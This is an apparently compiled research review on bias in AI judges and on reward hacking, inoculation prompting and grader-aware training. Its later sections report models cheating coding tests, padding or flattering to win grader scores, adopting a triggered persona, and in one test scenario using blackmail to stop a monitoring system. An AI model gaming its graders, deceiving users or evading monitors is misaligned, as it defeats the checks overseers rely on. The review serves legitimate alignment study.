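*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the judge unchanged and adds a smaller model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to review its verdicts. The detector receives the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases: length, position, a claimed majority opinion and emotional tone. It writes an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If the answer is yes, the judge reads the analysis and decides again, until the detector finds no bias or the judge reaches a set number of rounds.

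To get verdicts known to be biased for training the detector, Yang and colleagues made an ordinary and a biased version of each question. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the biased one. A large reasoning model then analysed each verdict without seeing the label. They kept about 1,670 analyses that reached the correct conclusion, and trained open models of 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to write similar ones. On 500 new verdicts, half of them biased, these detectors were right 66%, 79%, 82% and 83% of the time.

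In the ordinary version of the length test, the judge chooses between a correct worked solution to a school mathematics problem and a wrong one of similar length. The biased version keeps only the final number of the correct solution, so the judge might have to choose between "25" and a long, wrong solution that ends in 5. The table gives the accuracy of the eight judges, with the 8-billion-parameter detector in the last column.

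| Judge | Both answers show working | Correct answer is only a number | Only a number, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 53% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 76% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 23% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92% | 74% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 47% | 20% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93% | 56% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 96% | 62% | 94% |

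For five of the judges, the detector brought accuracy back to within 2 points of its level on the ordinary version, as removing a bias should. Llama 3.1-8B reached 92%, although removing its length bias should only have brought it back to about 47%, since it did no better than chance when both answers showed their working. The detector is a reasoning model that can probably solve these problems itself, so part of the gain may come from a more capable model supplying the answer.

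The test also measures more than a preference for length, because a reader who can't do the sum has some reason to trust the answer that shows its working.

A detector could do well on this test by calling every verdict for the longer answer biased. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a set in which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got every case wrong, while the one trained on written analyses remained accurate. The check covers only the detector's labels, not what the judges decided after reading its analyses. Yin and colleagues' self-critique results have no comparable check.

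Reading the detector's analysis helps a judge more than a warning alone. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72% to 76% when the detector told it only whether its verdict was biased, and to 91% when it could read the detector's reasoning. A plain bias warning helped Llama 3.1-70B even less, raising its accuracy from 56% to 58%.

The average gain on length was 26 points with the smallest detector and 41 with the largest. Gains on the other biases were smaller. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, they were about 10 points for claimed majority opinion and 9 for emotional tone. The smallest detector didn't help with tone. The method also worked on factual questions, although the detector's training examples of length bias were all from mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the factual questions rose from 71% to 80% with the 8-billion-parameter detector and to 88% with the largest. Each review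 took 6.6 seconds on average. All eight judges are models from 2024, so newer ones may have less to gain.

### Judges that think before they answer

A judge can also do its own reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. These models can either answer directly or think first, so the same model could serve as both a thinking and a non-thinking judge.

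For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used over eight times as much. Thinking helped most on reasoning questions and on deliberately difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chats even with thinking, so a judge needs some ability before reasoning can help it.

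Jayarao and colleagues tested length bias by having another model make the worse answer wordier. The 4-billion-parameter judge kept 74% of its verdicts without thinking and 83% with thinking.

Some of that improvement probably came from the judge becoming steadier overall. The researchers also added an irrelevant sentence about one assistant's volunteering at an animal shelter. On reasoning questions, the non-thinking judge changed 16% of its verdicts after this sentence and only 12% after padding, so length alone can't explain its changes there. The difficult chats give better evidence of a length bias. Without thinking, padding changed 25 more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant sentence did, and with thinking it changed 17 more. By that rough comparison, thinking removed about a third of the length effect, though the two tests used different samples.

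*Judging the Judges* found similar partial gains from asking ordinary models to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown bias fell from +0.76 to +0.60, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from +0.68 to +0.49. Claude's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 74% to 87%. But most of the formatting preference remained, and reasoning didn't reliably reduce length bias.

Length also biases models trained to reason. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it turned 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts into wrong ones, about twice the share for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

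A judge can also use its reasoning to justify a biased verdict, as DeepSeek-R1 did when Wang and colleagues tested it with a false claim about majority opinion. The written justification may not mention what really influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) proposes testing for this by labeling an answer as the work of an expert, or as dating from 1950, and checking whether the label changes the verdict without appearing in the judge's stated reasons.

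### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

Christian and Mazor tested whether a model can work out what it would have decided without a piece of information. They took 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They made 520 prompts by describing the person as each combination of two genders and four races. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario that left out gender and race.

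The test compared each model's log-odds of "yes" against "no" on a prompt with its log-odds on the blinded version of that prompt. A smaller distance between the two meant the model came closer to deciding as if it hadn't seen the information that blinding removes. The models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Instruction | Distance from blinded answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from blinded answer, GPT-4.1 |
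|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

These distances are large. If the blinded answer is evenly split between "yes" and "no", a shift of 3.85 towards "yes" makes "yes" 98% likely. Every instruction increased the distance, and the most direct request for the blinded decision increased it most.

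Average differences between groups nevertheless shrank somewhat. Suppose a model's log-odds of saying "yes" are 1 when it is blinded to gender, 2 for a man and 0.5 for a woman. The gap between the man and the woman is 1.5, and their average distance from the blinded answer is 0.75. If an instruction moves both to 4, the gap disappears but the average distance rises to 3. The model now treats them alike, but differently from how it would if it didn't know their gender. Something similar happened in the experiment, where the instructions often made the models more inclined to say "yes" overall.

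An instruction could also reverse a bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by a margin nearly three times as large.

The large average distances are an imperfect measure of harm because they don't show how many decisions changed. A move from 5 to 14 in log-odds adds 9 to the distance, but the answer is almost certainly "yes" either way. The shift towards "yes" was strongest in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no", though, so at least some of the movement was in a range where it could change the decision.

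Christian and Mazor also showed the model the full scenario, followed it with a redacted version in the same conversation, and asked the model to answer as if it had seen only the redacted one. Race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect, but GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 away from its blinded answers, almost twice as far as with no instruction. A developer who shows a judge the original answers and then a cleaned-up copy may have the same problem.

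### A fresh copy that never saw the information

Unlike a person, a model can send the question to a copy of itself that never had the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its answer.

The models didn't use the tool reliably on their own. GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without that information. It never called the tool when told only not to discriminate. Its redacted prompts never stated the person's race or gender, but up to a third still contained a gendered pronoun.

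The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave each model the fresh copy's answer, which both models overwhelmingly followed. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

A second experiment is closer to what a judge does. The models read two accounts of a dispute, such as one between roommates over washing up, and chose a side. The text stayed the same, but the prompt labelled one account as the user's. Across 60 disputes, moving that label from one account to the other shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by an average of 9.34 in the user's favour. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 clearly overcorrected, with a shift of 5.94 against the user.

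The fresh copy was given the same accounts under neutral names such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time. It followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. Some bias towards the user therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone. The paper puts Qwen's overall rate at 85%, which is lower than its rates for the two kinds of verdict, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

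Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they sided with the user despite having access to an unbiased verdict. That is a lot to infer from a gap of 5 to 7 points. A model might, without intending to favour anyone, give more weight to a second opinion that agrees with its first impression. But overriding the unbiased verdict leaves a record that a developer can inspect, unlike a bias in a single verdict.

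### When more evidence misleads the judge

If judges could properly weigh any information they were given, showing them the reasoning behind an answer should help them assess it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by having judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect, with and without the reasoning that led to them. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by a small Qwen model, which got 23% of them right.

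| Judge | Answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Verdicts that were right, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80% → 93% | 39% → 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 88% | 58% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | 44% → 41% | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% → 35% | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% → 19% | 76% → 84% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when they saw fluent reasoning. DeepSeek and Claude used the reasoning to find errors, but Claude also rejected too many correct answers, about 44%, up from 9%. All the judges accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, so well-written but wrong reasoning may mislead even strong judges.

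Accuracy alone can hide this effect. On easy mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning. But with the reasoning it accepted 99% of the answers, and a judge that accepted every answer would have been 94% accurate.

Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into the reasoning without changing the final answers. The sentences reduced the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 49% to 18% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39% when placed at the end. Odd digressions are some reason to distrust an author, but their position shouldn't matter this much.

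### What a developer can hide

A developer can delete a model's name or a claim about what most people prefer without losing anything of value. Length is harder to remove, because cutting words may cut content. Regression corrections are a form of insulation applied after the verdict. To insulate the judge beforehand, a developer can remove formatting, rewrite the answers or replace them with a list of their claims.

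**Removing formatting.** *Judging the Judges* recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, but doesn't test whether this improves verdicts. A script can do it without changing any words, which makes it the safest of these options. However, "#" marks a heading in markdown but a comment in many programming languages, so a careless script could damage the commands in a Git tutorial. Even a careful script removes layout that helps readers follow the steps, so the judge can't give credit for it. The answers also stay as long as before.

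**Rewriting both answers to the same length** would hide length from the judge directly, but someone has to decide what to add or cut. Stretching the answer "No, it is 7 times 13" to 300 words means inventing material, and cutting a tutorial to 40 words removes what made it useful.

Wording is also hard to hold constant. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) builds test pairs by having GPT-4o polish each answer separately under the same instructions, which forbid changing facts or conclusions. This is meant to preserve the balance of style between the two answers.

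But rewriting tends to pull different texts towards one style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied personal narratives rewritten by three models. Average word length rose by 8.5% and one measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. The changes went in the same direction whether the prompt asked the models to improve the text, rewrite it or preserve the author's voice. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, while Claude split them. If rewriting has the same effect on answers, a clear one and a muddled one will look more alike, and the judge will miss a real difference in quality.

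Even perfectly rewriting answers to equal length would leave some related biases in place. When Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths of answers about pictures, most of the judges' preference for the more informative answer remained.

In checklist grading, one model extracts the claims from an answer, and a judge or program checks them against a list of requirements or a source. The grader never sees the answer's length, tone or layout. Extra length raises the score only when it adds something the user needs. For the question about 91, the list might require a statement that the number isn't prime and a pair of factors, so the short answer and the 300-word one would both get full marks. For the Git tutorial, the list might require installation steps, commands and common errors, so the complete version would score higher than a forty-word reply.

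The scoring rule can bring length bias back. An answer with thirty claims has more chances to contain an error than one with five, so counting errors penalises long answers, while counting correct claims rewards them. Scoring the share of requirements that an answer meets avoids both biases.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho provide some evidence for this approach. They used a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another, and linked each claim in an answer to evidence in the source. Their method found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on source passages, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge that also saw the source, and it raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. But on news summaries, which paraphrase their sources, it scored 52% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

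The checklist has to suit the task. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter judge was 95% accurate on safety questions with detailed rubrics, compared with 88% with thinking. In *Judging the Judges*, a generic rubric covering qualities such as accuracy and clarity lowered Llama 3.3-70B's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 58.5%. The judges in both studies still saw the full answers, so these results measure the effect of the checklist, not of blinding.

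A list of claims also omits the qualities of the writing, so the grader can't assess whether the explanation is easy to follow. It has no basis for preferring the short answer about 91, although most readers would.

### Why the two sides get different results

The evidence that reasoning helps comes mostly from questions with a known answer. A judge that checks the arithmetic can find the right solution regardless of its length, so it doesn't need to estimate how biased it is. Decisions about loans or scholarships can't be checked this way. The model can rely only on its own inclination, and it has no way to measure how much of that comes from information it should ignore.

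The two sides also measure success differently. Yang and colleagues count correct verdicts, while Christian and Mazor measure the distance from the model's own blinded answer. These measures can conflict because blinding removes the hidden feature's influence but doesn't make the judge good at the task. Suppose a blinded judge has log-odds of −1 for the better of two answers, and reasoning moves this to +3. The verdict is now right, which improves accuracy, but the log-odds are 4 away from the blinded answer.

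Christian and Mazor's models also had to "ignore" race and gender without reasoning in writing, because the researchers read the log-odds of the first word of the reply. Tu and colleagues likewise had their judges give verdicts without reasoning first. These results are strong evidence against relying on a bare instruction or on a judge's first impression of persuasive text, but weaker evidence against relying on a judge that can reason about both answers before deciding.

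In the decision scenarios, the fair choice is the one made without knowing the person's race or gender, so the blinded answer is a sensible standard. Length also differs from race and gender because it is partly a result of the answer's content. A judge that somehow ignored length and everything that comes with it would be wrong about the tutorial.

### Combining the two

A practical design can remove the bias triggers that are safe to delete and leave the judge to reason about the rest. The developer removes model names and claims about popularity, puts both answers into the same format where that does no damage, and then has the judge or a detector check the verdict for length bias. Tu and colleagues' results suggest showing a weak judge only the final answer, while a strong one may benefit from also seeing the reasoning behind it.

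Christian and Mazor's fresh-copy method suggests another way to combine the two approaches. One copy of the judge sees only the extracted claims and gives a verdict. A second copy sees the full answers and that verdict, and has to explain any departure from it. "The longer answer includes the command that the user asked for" is a good reason to depart, but "the longer answer is more thorough" is a reason to look again. This extends their method to a task they didn't test, and it at least doubles the number of calls.

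When the two verdicts disagree, it would be better to send the comparison to a person or a stronger judge than to call it a tie. *Judging the Judges* called a tie when a judge changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, this rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct verdicts from 73% to 62%.

A developer can also narrow what the judge sees without hiding anything important. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught almost as many errors as one given the full text. When they numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.4 to 2.9 per error-free answer. The same requirement could apply to praise, so that a judge preferring the longer answer would have to quote the passage that justified its preference.

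A checklist for the blog post about Hawaii could cover the facts and anything the user explicitly asked for. A judge would still have to read the whole post to assess whether it is enjoyable, and would therefore see how long it is.

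## What changes when the model being trained is told what its grader favours?

A policy that is told what its grader favours can use that to score higher. Suppose a developer adds "graders tend to favour long answers" to a prompt. A judge given this prompt may discount length, since it has no reward to gain from long answers, but a policy given it during training may pad its answers.

Some models trained on documents about exploiting a reward went on to exploit rewards more often. But when researchers trained models under a prompt that openly asked for a flaw, the models usually showed less of that flaw once the prompt was removed. These experiments covered flattery, false agreement and cheating on code tests. None tested length, so any conclusion about padding is a guess.

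### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Padding an answer for a grader that scores longer answers higher is a mild form of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model hacks more after training on text about reward hacking. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set describes a Claude that exploits its reward whenever it can, in training environments that are easy to exploit. The other describes a Claude that never does, in secure environments. Neither set contains an example of reward hacking.

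The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited reward hacking. One task asks for an impressive description of an abstract artwork. An answer counts as a hack if it uses pretentious language with little content, which is close to what a grader with a style bias rewards.

| Measure | Before the documents | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
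|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku model | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The effect wasn't universal. A model one size below XL didn't hack more after the "always hacks" documents, and the researchers don't know why.

Hu and colleagues also trained the Haiku models briefly on answer format alone and then tested them for political sycophancy. The "always hacks" documents increased sycophancy and the "never hacks" documents reduced it. More realistic training afterwards weakened these effects considerably. No significant effect on sycophancy remained after supervised training on Anthropic's production data, but some smaller effects remained after reinforcement learning.

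The researchers present this as preliminary work, and it used up to 150 million tokens of documents on one theme. The documents also state both that the reward is easy to exploit and that Claude exploits it, so a model could have picked up the character they describe without using any information about its grader. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about what a policy would do if it were told only that its grader favours long answers.

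In a later experiment, Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. They then used GRPO to train the model on coding problems where it could cheat the tests. Training on the documents made the model learn to cheat faster and more reliably.

The model also behaved worse in other settings, such as a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. This spread from one narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. On a combined measure of misalignment, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and cheating runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. But when Jose and Stastny put similar approval in the training prompt, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. They suggest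 that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment, although the model spoke well of reward hacking when asked.

### Asking for the flaw during training

The prompt in that experiment is an example of inoculation prompting, which two teams described in October 2025. When training answers teach something useful but also contain a flaw, the developer adds an instruction to produce the flaw to the training prompts, trains on the unchanged answers, and removes the instruction before people use the model.

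Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

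They propose that the instruction makes the flaw less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. If the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish, a Spanish training answer gives a strong signal (about 1 − 0.01 = 0.99) to make Spanish more likely. If the instruction has already raised the chance to 95%, the signal is only 0.05. Like the bias-only expert in Shen and colleagues' reward model, the instruction accounts for the flaw, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn.

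Two results from Tan and colleagues support this. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw had no effect, and an instruction that relied on a made-up association worked only after the model had learned that association.

### Flattery and false agreement

The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested sycophancy, a flaw that biased graders do reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In each example, the user proposes a correct answer, and the model praises the user and confirms it. A model trained on these examples also tends to confirm wrong answers.

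Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this false agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but they mostly failed to reduce false agreement and sometimes increased it. So an instruction may have to name the exact flaw. A developer who asks for "flattery" in the training prompts could remove the praise and leave the false agreement.

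In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) repeated the test on larger models, using a version of the method that adds some clean examples. Qwen3.6-27B confirmed wrong answers 29.8% of the time after ordinary training and 17.7% after inoculation. The rate for OLMo-3.1-32B hardly changed (14.9% and 14.7%), though it was lower to begin with.

Another experiment by Wichers and colleagues is closer to the problem of a biased grader, because the model being trained gives scores. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. With the best wording, stating the ambiance pattern in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy. Specific statements worked better than vague ones, and a statement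 about an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

The same idea might help when training an LLM judge on human preferences. The training prompts would state that raters in this dataset favour longer answers, and the developer would leave that statement out when using the judge. This could overcorrect, because the link between length and quality is partly real, unlike the ambiance pattern.

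### When the policy writes its own training answers

Wichers and colleagues trained only on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the answers, so instructing it to pad them will also produce more padding for the grader to reward.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that adding one line to the training prompt, presenting reward hacking as acceptable, reduced final misalignment by 75% to 90%. The policy still hacked more than 99% of the time, so the line limited the wider misalignment without preventing the hacking. With a length-biased grader, the padding is itself the problem, so the method helps only if the model stops padding once the line is removed.

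The evidence is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time under the training prompt and almost never once that prompt was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked coding tests in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt, compared with about 50% under the training prompt without any remedy. Results varied widely between runs. Jose and Stastny mention an outside replication that found no measurable benefit against emergent misalignment.

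Recontextualisation, which Ariana Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids asking the policy for the flaw when it writes. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the policy generates answers under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. Applied to length, it would work like this:

1. The policy receives a question with the instruction "Don't pad your answer" and writes several answers.
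2. The grader scores them, and may still favour the longest.
3. The developer replaces the instruction with "Padding is fine here".
4. The training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely under the new instruction.

The discouraging instruction should keep most padding out of the answers. If some gets through and is rewarded, the policy learns to pad when an instruction permits it. At deployment, with neither instruction present, it should pad less than a policy trained in the ordinary way.

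### The flaw can come back

Inoculation ties a flaw to a prompt, and other prompts can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave his name as its own 31% of the time. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

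This could be a serious drawback for length. Users rarely ask a model to adopt an unexpected character, but they often ask for detailed answers or tell it not to ramble. An instruction about padding would share words with those requests, which might then bring the padding back.

Training a model on its own answers helps somewhat. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, with the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. This may be evidence against recontextualisation, which trains the policy on answers it wrote under a different prompt, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that method.

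Africa and Holmes tried to close this gap by replacing the English instruction with a newly learned token that users can't type, then deleting the token before deployment. This worked well for harmful advice about sport and finance but failed for sycophancy, where Qwen still confirmed 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 17.7% with the English instruction.

Inoculation prompting has other drawbacks. A developer has to know about the flaw in advance. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection fades with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to produce the flaw on request. Anthropic seems to find these drawbacks acceptable in some cases. According to Africa and Holmes, it used the method in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

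### Describing the grader accurately

A developer can also accurately describe the grader to the model being trained. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) state in each training prompt how easily the grader can be swayed, then describe a strict grader at deployment.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with PPO to check a user's answers to one-digit additions. When the user was wrong, correcting the user earned 1 point and agreeing earned *s* points, where *s*, the grader's suggestibility, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. A policy told that *s* is 0.6 earns more by correcting the user, and one told that *s* is 1.4 earns more by agreeing. If *s* is spread evenly over its range, a policy that isn't told its value earns 1 point on average either way, so it has no incentive to correct the user.

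At deployment, the prompt gave the grader's suggestibility as 0%, a value outside the training range. The policy trained with labels agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a policy trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. The policy learned to use the label in six of nine runs.

Here, telling the policy about its grader's weakness reduced the flaw. But the experiment favoured the method, because honesty earned more reward in roughly half of the training range. A grader that nearly always prefers the longer answer would give the policy far fewer examples of brevity being rewarded. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant. Asking for an unbiased answer afterwards raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before the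 training, so the method recovered less than half of the loss.

### Should the policy be kept uninformed?

The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites Anthropic's result on documents as a reason for caution, because published descriptions of how AI might misbehave could make that behaviour more likely. By the same reasoning, a developer would keep descriptions of a grader's weaknesses out of the policy's training data. This has little downside within one company, but published research on length bias is already in text that models may learn from.

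A policy can also find the bias by trial and error, even if it isn't told about it. The policies that Singhal and colleagues trained grew wordier although nobody had told them that the reward model favoured long answers. More capable agents may try to find out for themselves what the grader favours. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators judged that the agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

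Not telling the policy what its grader favours is therefore a sensible default, but at best it delays exploitation of a biased grader. Qi and colleagues, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, think some reward hacking will get through in very large training runs whatever developers do. They recommend searching the training environments for weaknesses, monitoring the policy's behaviour, and using inoculation prompting to limit the harm from any reward hacking that remains.

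A developer trying inoculation against padding should start with a reward model that has as little length bias as possible. They should then test the trained policy without the inoculation instruction, with it, and with ordinary requests for more or less detail. The tests should measure confidence and sycophancy as well as length, in case the policy has learned to exploit another feature instead.
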